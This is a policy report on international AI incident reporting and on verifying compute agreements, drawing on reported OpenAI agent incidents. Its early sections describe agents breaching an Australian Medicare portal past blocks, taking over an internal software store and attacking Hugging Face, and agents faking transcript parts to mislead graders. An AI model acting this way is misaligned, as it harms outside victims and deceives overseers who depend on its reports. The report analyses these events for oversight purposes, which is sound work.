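| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard | Central government |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York, where it was still the 23rd | The public |

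OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It attributed the wait between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Albanese said Sam Altman had conceded that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports.

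Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI took at most 54 to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period, because it runs from when the developer becomes aware of the breach. Counting from 12 August, a 24-hour limit would have ended on 13 August and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its deadline would have been 17 August, more than three weeks before the email.

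However, none of these rules covered the case. Nobody died or was injured, so California's definition probably didn't apply. The EU's law barely covers models that a company uses only internally, and reports under it go to Brussels, which has no duty to pass them to Canberra. The code's five-day limit would have helped most, if it had also covered unreleased models and required companies to report to the victim's government.

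Shortening the first 54 days would require a rule that developers search for incidents. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If developers had been required to search their logs every week for agents that had accessed outside systems without permission, OpenAI might have found the breach in June. The results would depend on the quality of the search software, but this agent had tried several times to get past blocks on the portal, which is the kind of pattern software can find.

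Australia was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email. The mailbox was open to the public and attracted hoaxes, so a message about a rogue agent did not stand out. Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the same international network as the American and British testers. If that network had kept a duty officer in each country, OpenAI could have phoned one.

### Hugging Face

In the Hugging Face case, people inside OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the break-in. The dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

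| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store, and shut it down |
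| 6 July | OpenAI reported the software's flaw to JFrog, the company that makes it |
| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed, and a day later agents began reaching the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
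| 20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face's and realised that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | METR published its investigation |

OpenAI told the public a day after it linked the attack to its own agents, so a reporting deadline starting from that discovery would have changed almost nothing. Hugging Face, the victim, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the attack ended, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

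A rule on reporting near misses would have alerted a monitoring body sooner. On 5 July the agents seized part of their developer's own network, but nobody outside was harmed. If developers had been required to report containment failures within 24 hours, the body would have heard by 6 July, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did notify JFrog that quickly about the flaw in its software. Security researchers have long had a custom of reporting flaws to software makers, but there was no similar custom for reporting what the agents had done.

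It is less certain that a notice would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed testing on 7 July, and a recipient without technical staff would probably have accepted OpenAI's judgement. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' message board meant. But a specialist who had seen similar notices from other developers might have understood it, and could have asked for a longer pause.

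A shared registry would also have helped after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and on 17 July the two companies were in contact without knowing they were discussing the same event. If Hugging Face had sent its evidence to a body that could query every large developer, OpenAI might have made the match three days earlier. The registry that some 400 scientists requested in October, as Report described, could do this only if victims as well as developers submitted their evidence.

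### Investigating

Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back once to clear up questions and once to give them a fuller set of transcripts. They took no payment beyond about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models.

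OpenAI (2026) first said that its models broke in to get test solutions, but METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The difference affects what other developers should fix, since hiding the answers would not deter an agent that is studying the grader.

OpenAI also controlled the terms of the review. It limited the period covered to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded its response to the incident, so METR could not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR stated that the report noted anything else important that OpenAI removed. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and wrote that this had affected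 some of their drafting decisions.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted developers to give outsiders the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. International aviation rules are a useful comparison for incidents that cross borders. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, the countries where it was built and registered may take part, and a preliminary report is due within 30 days. Under these rules, Australia would have led the Medicare inquiry, and American officials could have taken part.

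METR found that AI agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, to mislead the software they thought would grade them. A monitoring body should therefore ask for records that the agents could not have edited, such as network logs, alongside the transcripts.

### Nineteen cases

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company rated two of the latest four as critical and had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The total says little about how OpenAI compares with its competitors, because a published count is the product of three things:

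published cases = incidents × share the company detects × share it discloses.

If one developer has 100 incidents, detects half and discloses 80% of those, it publishes 40. If another has 200, detects a tenth and discloses half of those, it publishes ten. Judged by published reports, the second looks four times safer, although it has twice as many incidents. OpenAI said that its first six reports were not a full account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

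Charting incidents by publication date can also mislead. OpenAI's cases would appear to surge in the autumn, though most happened in the spring and early summer. A monitoring body should record when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer reported it. The gaps between those dates are a better measure of a developer's conduct than the number of cases.

To estimate how much is missing, a body could borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. It compares two lists compiled separately, one from the developer and one from victims, journalists and security firms:

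total ≈ developer's cases × outsiders' cases ÷ cases on both lists.

If the developer discloses 20 break-ins, outsiders find 10, and 5 appear on both lists, the total is about 20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40. This assumes that the lists are independent, but conspicuous break-ins tend to appear on both, so the real total is probably higher. The method also cannot count events that stay inside the company. For those, an outside examiner could run the same search software on a random sample of each developer's transcripts and report the rate per million runs, which would also account for some developers running far more agents than others.

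Governments can easily make under-reporting worse by punishing those who report many incidents. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA scheme that removes names, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for unintentional violations they report. A similar scheme could work for near misses at AI companies. It would be harder to justify where a crime has a victim. Australia's taskforce, for example, is considering whether OpenAI's agent broke the law.

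### How the WHO hears about outbreaks

Infectious diseases pose much the same problem, because the government that knows first has reasons to keep quiet. China took about three months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak later named SARS, which began in November 2002. In 2005 governments revised the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty with 196 parties. Each state must now be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event may be an international emergency. The limit on assessment is worth copying for AI incidents. Under the same two limits, OpenAI could have spent two days "validating" after 12 August and would have had to report by 15 August.

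The regulations also use four questions to decide what must be reported. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report it if at least two answers are yes. A version for AI might ask whether a system acted outside its limits, whether it reached anyone else's computers, whether it affected another country and whether other developers' systems could do the same. For the Medicare breach, all four answers are yes. For the events of 5 July at OpenAI, two are, because the agents had exceeded their limits and had used a flaw in software that other companies also run. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have had to report those events before the attack on Hugging Face.

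Each state must also keep an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Canberra had no such office to receive OpenAI's email. The WHO may act on unofficial sources and ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's China office learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. The WHO asked Beijing for details the next day and received them on 3 January, later than the regulations allow.

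States that break the WHO's reporting rules face no penalty. In September 2019 the WHO heard unofficially of a suspected Ebola death in Tanzania, and the government did not provide the clinical data it requested. The WHO said so publicly, which is about the strongest step it can take. States that follow the rules can also suffer for it. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. An AI body with the WHO's powers would probably see the same behaviour, and its right to use unofficial sources would matter more than its reporting deadline.

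### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to set up their own notification system, but they still had no working system by mid-November. VOA reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed it as a way to keep an incident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. The two governments had also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

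Nothing reported from the Shenzhen summit on 19 November suggests that the leaders brought the mechanism into operation. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports Bessent's statement after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement, but it does not mention the mechanism. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety guardrails without saying what they were. The promise about military decisions is useful, but it does not require either side to report anything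 to the other.

Even a working hotline between Washington and Beijing could pass on only what the two governments know. In September OpenAI was still developing proposals for how to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might therefore learn of the break-in the same day, while Washington might still be waiting for the company to report it voluntarily.

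## Checking declarations and looking for hidden projects

Finding a secret training project is probably the hardest job a monitoring body could take on, because the developer won't report it and, unless something goes wrong, there is no victim to report it either. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes good verification as early and reliable. A warning is early if it comes before the cheating country has gained a meaningful advantage. To meet that standard, a monitoring body would have to start with a list of chips.

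### From a declaration to a confirmed fact

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies with thousands of AI chips make two confidential declarations, one of the chips they own and one of what they use them for. A company could then cheat in four ways. It could describe a training run falsely, describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule, run something undeclared on declared chips, or keep undeclared chips. A company that cheats will choose the way least likely to be caught, so the monitoring body's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of catching that kind. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but find only 40% of hidden sites, the body's chance is about 40%, and sending more inspectors to the declared sites will not raise it.

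The baseline is the list of chips, which gives each chip's type, serial number, owner and location. This list is much less sensitive than the declaration of use, which involves models and code. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The body then compares the baseline with records that the declaring country does not control. Suppose a country declares 400,000 imported chips and the sellers' records show 430,000 shipped there. The other 30,000 may be in a warehouse, broken, resold abroad or running at a hidden site. For chips that a country makes itself, inspectors would also have to visit the factories.

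On site, inspectors don't need to count everything. If a share f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for n chips chosen at random, their chance of discovering at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips are missing, checking about 230 randomly chosen chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site should hold 20,000 chips or 200,000. If only one in a thousand is missing, the same chance takes about 2,300 checks. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves and read the serial numbers off the chips, because an empty server case looks much like a full one.

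Between visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved the chips, and guards at the gates can check what leaves. From 1988, American inspectors checked what left a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

Some discrepancies will remain unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome steps: ask for clarification, investigate the specific issue, apply more intrusive checks to it, demand a temporary pause in the use of the chips concerned, and impose a partial penalty. For the 30,000 missing chips, the first step might be a request for resale invoices within two weeks. The founders should agree on the steps and deadlines beforehand, because once a discrepancy appears, any request will look like an accusation.

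### What inspectors could check today

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods available for checking three kinds of claim. Scher and Thiergart assume that the government being checked is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

| Claim | Possible with physical access and existing equipment | Needs new technology |
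|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are where the owner says | Reading serial numbers, cameras, checks at the gates | Chips that reliably report their own location |
| The chips are not part of a large training run | Restricting the connections between groups of chips, or switching chips off | Secure processors attached to the chips, or a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors can repeat part of the work |
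| The model under test is the one the company uses | Direct inspection of code and weights, if the developer allows it | Chips that run only code both sides have approved, and that can resist a state's hackers |

Most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research. They nevertheless concluded that governments could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. For example, an inspector in a data centre can see that a chip is there, so governments don't need a way to check its location remotely.

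The best example is the restriction on connections. In large training runs, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, but a chip answering customers' questions sends out only text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow connection to everything else. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes one byte. A pod would need about 2.2 hours to send one round of corrections over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and 10,000 rounds would take two and a half years. The same connection could easily carry text for thousands of customers. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them by camera without seeing any code.

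Scher and Thiergart admit that developers could change their methods to get round the limit, and that the limit would hamper permitted services that send images or video. Developers now also do a lot of training by letting a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes. Pods would hinder this training less, because the attempts use chips in much the same way as serving customers does.

Physical access is also what governments least want to give. Relying on it instead of technical checks replaces a technical problem with a political one, which helps only if the political problem is easier. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought secure location reporting was at least two years away, and the wait has not obviously become shorter. Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that, until research advanced, a capable state could probably get round checks built into chips or attached to them. A year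 later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still put the equipment for monitoring data centres one to two years away, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). There has been some practical progress on testing models confidentially. The UK AI Security Institute used the security features of existing chips in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, though experts have reasons to think a state could hack such chips.

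Two other methods, whistleblower schemes and interviews with staff, need no new hardware. Both can expose any of the four kinds of cheating and have long precedents, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

### How small a hidden site can be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. It argues that finding undeclared chips is the first of these tasks to become impossible as agreements cover smaller amounts of compute.

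Cooling is again the main clue. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, so it needs cooling equipment that is rare on buildings of that size. In the United States, 43% of the largest commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. The two time columns in the table assume one site using 8-bit arithmetic at 35% of peak speed.

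| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from outside | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 40 hours | 5.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | 17 days | 4.5 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hotel's or a hospital's | 5.5 months | 45 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a container | 4.5 years | 450 years |

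If nobody disguises the sites, a body that can find everything above 10,000 H100-equivalents can enforce a training limit of 10^27 FLOP fairly well, but a limit of 10^25 FLOP badly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor clusters as small as 16 H100 chips. Satellites could not help find a cluster that small, so enforcement would depend on tracking the chips.

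The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software found every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in his sample. Koopmanschap and Barten say intelligence agencies may do better. But a determined state could make a site harder to find by putting the chips in a smelter or a paper mill, which already draws a large and steady supply of electricity. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

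Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how many chips might be available for such a site. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. It assigned 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million would remain unaccounted for after more investigation.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In its plan for a joint American and Chinese regime, investigators locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China alone. As a party to the agreement, Beijing could find and declare those chips, but a government that wanted a secret reserve would most naturally build it from chips that appear in no official record.

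Someone who linked 300,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about eight weeks. The project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from its hidden 1.5%. Both figures could be right, since a 10^27 run matters less if the declared laboratories are far ahead. But the estimate of a decade is a forecast about research that nobody could observe, so an agreement should not depend on it.

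A cheat might instead spread the work over many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting superintelligence development, argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of locations and technicians to visit each one. Any of those technicians might report it. If 1,000 technicians each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the network in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The chance would be much lower in a country where reporting it meant prison.

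Some forbidden work might need few chips. Researchers can test a better training method in a rented office, and the best evidence of the project may be that its scientists have stopped publishing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, and groups the methods for covert projects separately from those for declared organisations and declared chips.

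### Following chips after the sale

Following a chip from the factory is easier than finding it later. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a registry of unique chip numbers, a documented chain of custody and random audits of buyers. Countries would have a reason to join, since only those that accepted the safeguards could import advanced chips.

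Without such a system, chips have been smuggled past export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, less than half the median estimate.

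American officials have hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers, either in the packaging or in the machines, according to an August 2025 Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers*. Resellers in China had begun to search deliveries for them. Secret trackers are useful for prosecutions, but an international body could hardly use them on its own members.

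A chip could also prove its rough location by replying to a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai. Its owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. The method can't distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen. It also fails if somebody extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another machine in Singapore could then answer for the chip.

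The other obstacle is trust in whoever designs the check. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote off switch, which Nvidia denied (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Even if China had agreed to location checks in principle, it would probably object to one built in by an American company unless Chinese engineers had examined the design, so both sides would need to be able to inspect the same device.

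The US rule of 16 November 2026 relies instead on customer records. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it applies to the combined total for linked sites. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 chips. These would draw under one megawatt, so a satellite could not distinguish the site from a hotel, and they would need about seven months for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

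Operators also need permission if they start renting to such a customer after the chips have arrived. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and those customers' owners. If the data centre refuses to supply this information, American officials will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American companies don't need the new licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil, but they must report every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the UAE now need a licence too, except in deals between approved companies.

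The approach has gaps. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese video company could rent far more than 750 chips to choose what its users watch, and somebody would have to check that it used them for nothing else. Chips may also reach China directly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the department's presumption that it would refuse certain sales there with case-by-case review. The text in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen remote users, but American officials have few ways to check this inside China.

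All these records belong to the US government or to companies under its authority. An international body would gain most if importing countries kept their own records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If the United States and Malaysia sent their figures to the same office, it could compare them, as the EU and the United States considered doing in 2022 with their own exports.

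### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA has checked states' nuclear declarations for more than half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, weigh and sample the contents, seal stores, install cameras and compare the results with the operator's accounts. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount a state would need to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that much fresh, weapons-usable material within about a month.

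An AI body could define its own significant quantity as the number of chips that could finish a forbidden run between two inspections:

chips = limit in FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × time between inspections).

Under the same assumptions as before, a project would need about 184,000 H100-equivalents to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP between inspections 90 days apart. With a limit of 10^25, it would need about 1,840. Inspectors could ignore small losses of chips under the higher limit, but under the lower one they would have to notice the loss of a few server racks' worth of machines.

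Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly and where they had found nothing wrong with the declared material. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors may visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that reveal past enrichment. An AI version would cover chip factories, server assembly and large electricity contracts, and would allow short-notice visits to any building that seemed to use too much power. Inspectors would have no equivalent of the wipes,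 because a training run leaves no physical residue, only logs that its owner can delete.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the agency plans for a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. The paper applies the resulting 10% miss rate to undeclared enrichment as well. That seems optimistic given Iraq's hidden program, since it is much easier to detect material missing from a known store than to find an unknown building.

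North Korea's case shows what can happen when inspectors find a discrepancy. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but the agency could do little about it except report the case to the UN Security Council.

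In one respect AI chips are the easier material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. In three other respects the comparison fails:

- Software can be copied. If plutonium leaves a store, the accounts no longer balance, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The copy can then run on far fewer chips than the training needed.
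- Chips have many lawful uses. The discovery of highly enriched uranium at an undeclared site is close to proof of wrongdoing. The discovery of 10,000 chips proves only that somebody owns a data centre.
- Progress is fast. Eight kilograms of plutonium has been the standard for decades, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year, so an AI body would have to keep lowering its limits and looking for smaller sites.

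Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks biological weapons are partly a better comparison. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system. Disputes over trade and commercial secrecy also contributed. Daley places large AI clusters between fermenters and missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose.

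### How many alarms are real

Suppose a body has three ways to find a hidden site. In any year, satellite images have a 30% chance of revealing it, electricity records 20% and whistleblowers 40%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.664, or about 66%.

Suppose the body watches 200 sites, of which two are undeclared AI projects and 198 are innocent, and its sources together raise a false alarm about 5% of the innocent sites in a year. On average, it would flag 1.3 real projects (2 × 0.664) and 9.9 innocent sites (198 × 0.05) that year. About 12% of the flagged sites would be real projects, so a government that treated every alarm as a violation would be wrong almost nine times in ten. If each of the three sources separately had a 5% false alarm rate, the share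 of real projects would drop to between 4% and 5%.

The remedy is a second check, such as a short visit. If the visit confirmed 80% of real projects and cleared 90% of innocent sites, about half of the sites still under suspicion would be real projects. The treaty banning all nuclear tests also uses two steps, with remote sensors detecting an event and inspectors then investigating it on site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that this treaty is not on track to enter into force.

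The 66% figure holds only if the three sources fail for different reasons. One skilled security team might hide the cooling, disguise the electricity supply and vet the staff. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careful, with detection chances of 10%, 5% and 15% from the three sources, and half are careless, with chances of 50%, 35% and 65%. The averages are still 30%, 20% and 40%, but the combined chance falls to 58%, and to only 27% for a careful project. In the worst case, where the weaker sources catch only what whistleblowers would have revealed anyway, the total is 40%. A body should therefore spend its money on sources that a single precaution cannot defeat together, even if each is weak.

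If the 66% yearly chance of discovering a site is spread evenly over the year, the chance of discovering it during an eight-week training run is about 15%. The body would usually learn of the run after it had ended, when the owner could already have copied the model. Construction and chip deliveries give the body more time to detect a site, which is another reason to watch supply chains.

Governments will disagree about how much certainty is enough, and Daley expects the disagreement to worsen. Inspectors who learn whether a training run was legal may also learn how fast a country can assemble chips or which sites work for its military. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand even more access. Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate, to see what it detects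 and what sensitive information it reveals.

In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. No seismologist had calculated either number. The two countries did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

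## Keeping the body independent, staffed and believed

Governments that want to monitor AI have not yet agreed on what they would be monitoring, whereas in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what a nuclear test was. A monitoring body with good satellite images can still fail if its members define the same term differently, or if nobody believes the people who signed its report.

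### One word with two meanings

The Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* lists 65 shared terms. Its experts set aside another 41 as "pending" in an annex because lawmakers or other institutions were still defining them. The pending terms include artificial intelligence, incident, harm, risk, developer and deployment. So although the EU and U.S. agreed on what a chatbot is, they had not agreed on what their planned risk tracker would count.

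This was reasonable because the EU was still negotiating its AI Act and officials didn't want to interfere. For the second edition, in 2024, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's experts added 13 terms and amended 24. They adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system but still did not define incident, harm or risk. They had asked outsiders for comments, received 34 contributions and discarded those about pending terms. They called the lack of comments on 24 of the original terms evidence of an emerging consensus, but it may only mean that people had little interest in those terms.

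On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in reports, websites and policy documents. Under the order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term where the order applies. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's explanation that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful."

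For now the new term covers exactly what US law already called artificial intelligence, but that may change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. He had to send the proposal to the president, but the order did not require anyone to publish it.

*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the term also had a meaning already. A senator's bill before Congress would ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An American official who writes "super intelligence" may mean any AI, even a spam filter, rather than the systems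 the bill would ban. To avoid this confusion, European negotiators asked in November for a note explaining that the term means artificial intelligence.

The damage would be easy to miss in a joint statistic. Suppose the EU reports 120 serious incidents in a year and the United States reports 200, for a total of 320. Congress then passes a definition that limits super intelligence to the most advanced systems. The same number of incidents occur the next year, but only 30 of the 200 American ones now qualify. The joint total falls to 150, and people could wrongly conclude that AI has become safer.

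A monitoring body can avoid most of this by storing incidents as individual records instead of totals. Each record would list plain attributes, such as whether the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model and whether the model reached computers outside the company. A FLOP count means the same thing in Brussels and Washington. Each government can then calculate a total under its own definition, and anyone else can calculate one under a single definition. When a member changes its definition, the body should publish at least one year counted both ways, as statistical offices do when they redefine unemployment.

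The problem also exists within the United States. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international industry standards. California's incident reports, for example, will still use the term “AI”.

### Members that do not report

Agreed definitions are of little use if members don't report. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has dealt with this problem for three decades. Its agreement on subsidies requires every member to report the subsidies it gives to particular companies or industries, or to state that it gives none. Reports for 2017 were due at the end of June that year, but the European Commission's 2018 paper on WTO reform found that 90 of the 164 members had still not filed by the end of March 2018.

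Some members fail to report subsidies for innocent reasons. A small finance ministry may not know what its regions and agencies hand out, and "subsidy" has a technical meaning that takes a lawyer to apply. Members also have reasons to hold back deliberately. Rivals can use a notification to choose which subsidies to challenge, although the agreement says that notifying a subsidy doesn't settle whether it is legal. Late filing has few consequences, and a member that files in full looks like a heavier subsidiser than a neighbour that files nothing. Similarly, publishing incidents can misleadingly make OpenAI look worse than companies that publish none.

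China joined the WTO in 2001, first reported its subsidies in 2006, and took about another decade to include those of its local governments. In 2011 the United States used a rule that lets one member report another's subsidies, and listed nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. The list was useful, but compiling it took a large trade ministry with a grievance. In 2017 the United States proposed penalties for late filers, such as losing the right to chair WTO bodies, but the members never adopted them.

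A wider trade council would have the same weakness. The EU and the United States did exchange figures on chip subsidies, but only two parties were involved and each badly wanted the other's figures. If a council of 25 members wanted to compare export and import records for AI chips, and members filed at the WTO's rate of about 45%, eleven would file. Only 55 of the 300 pairs of members would then have records from both sides, so officials could check 18% of the routes. The countries that didn't file would probably include the ones smugglers preferred.

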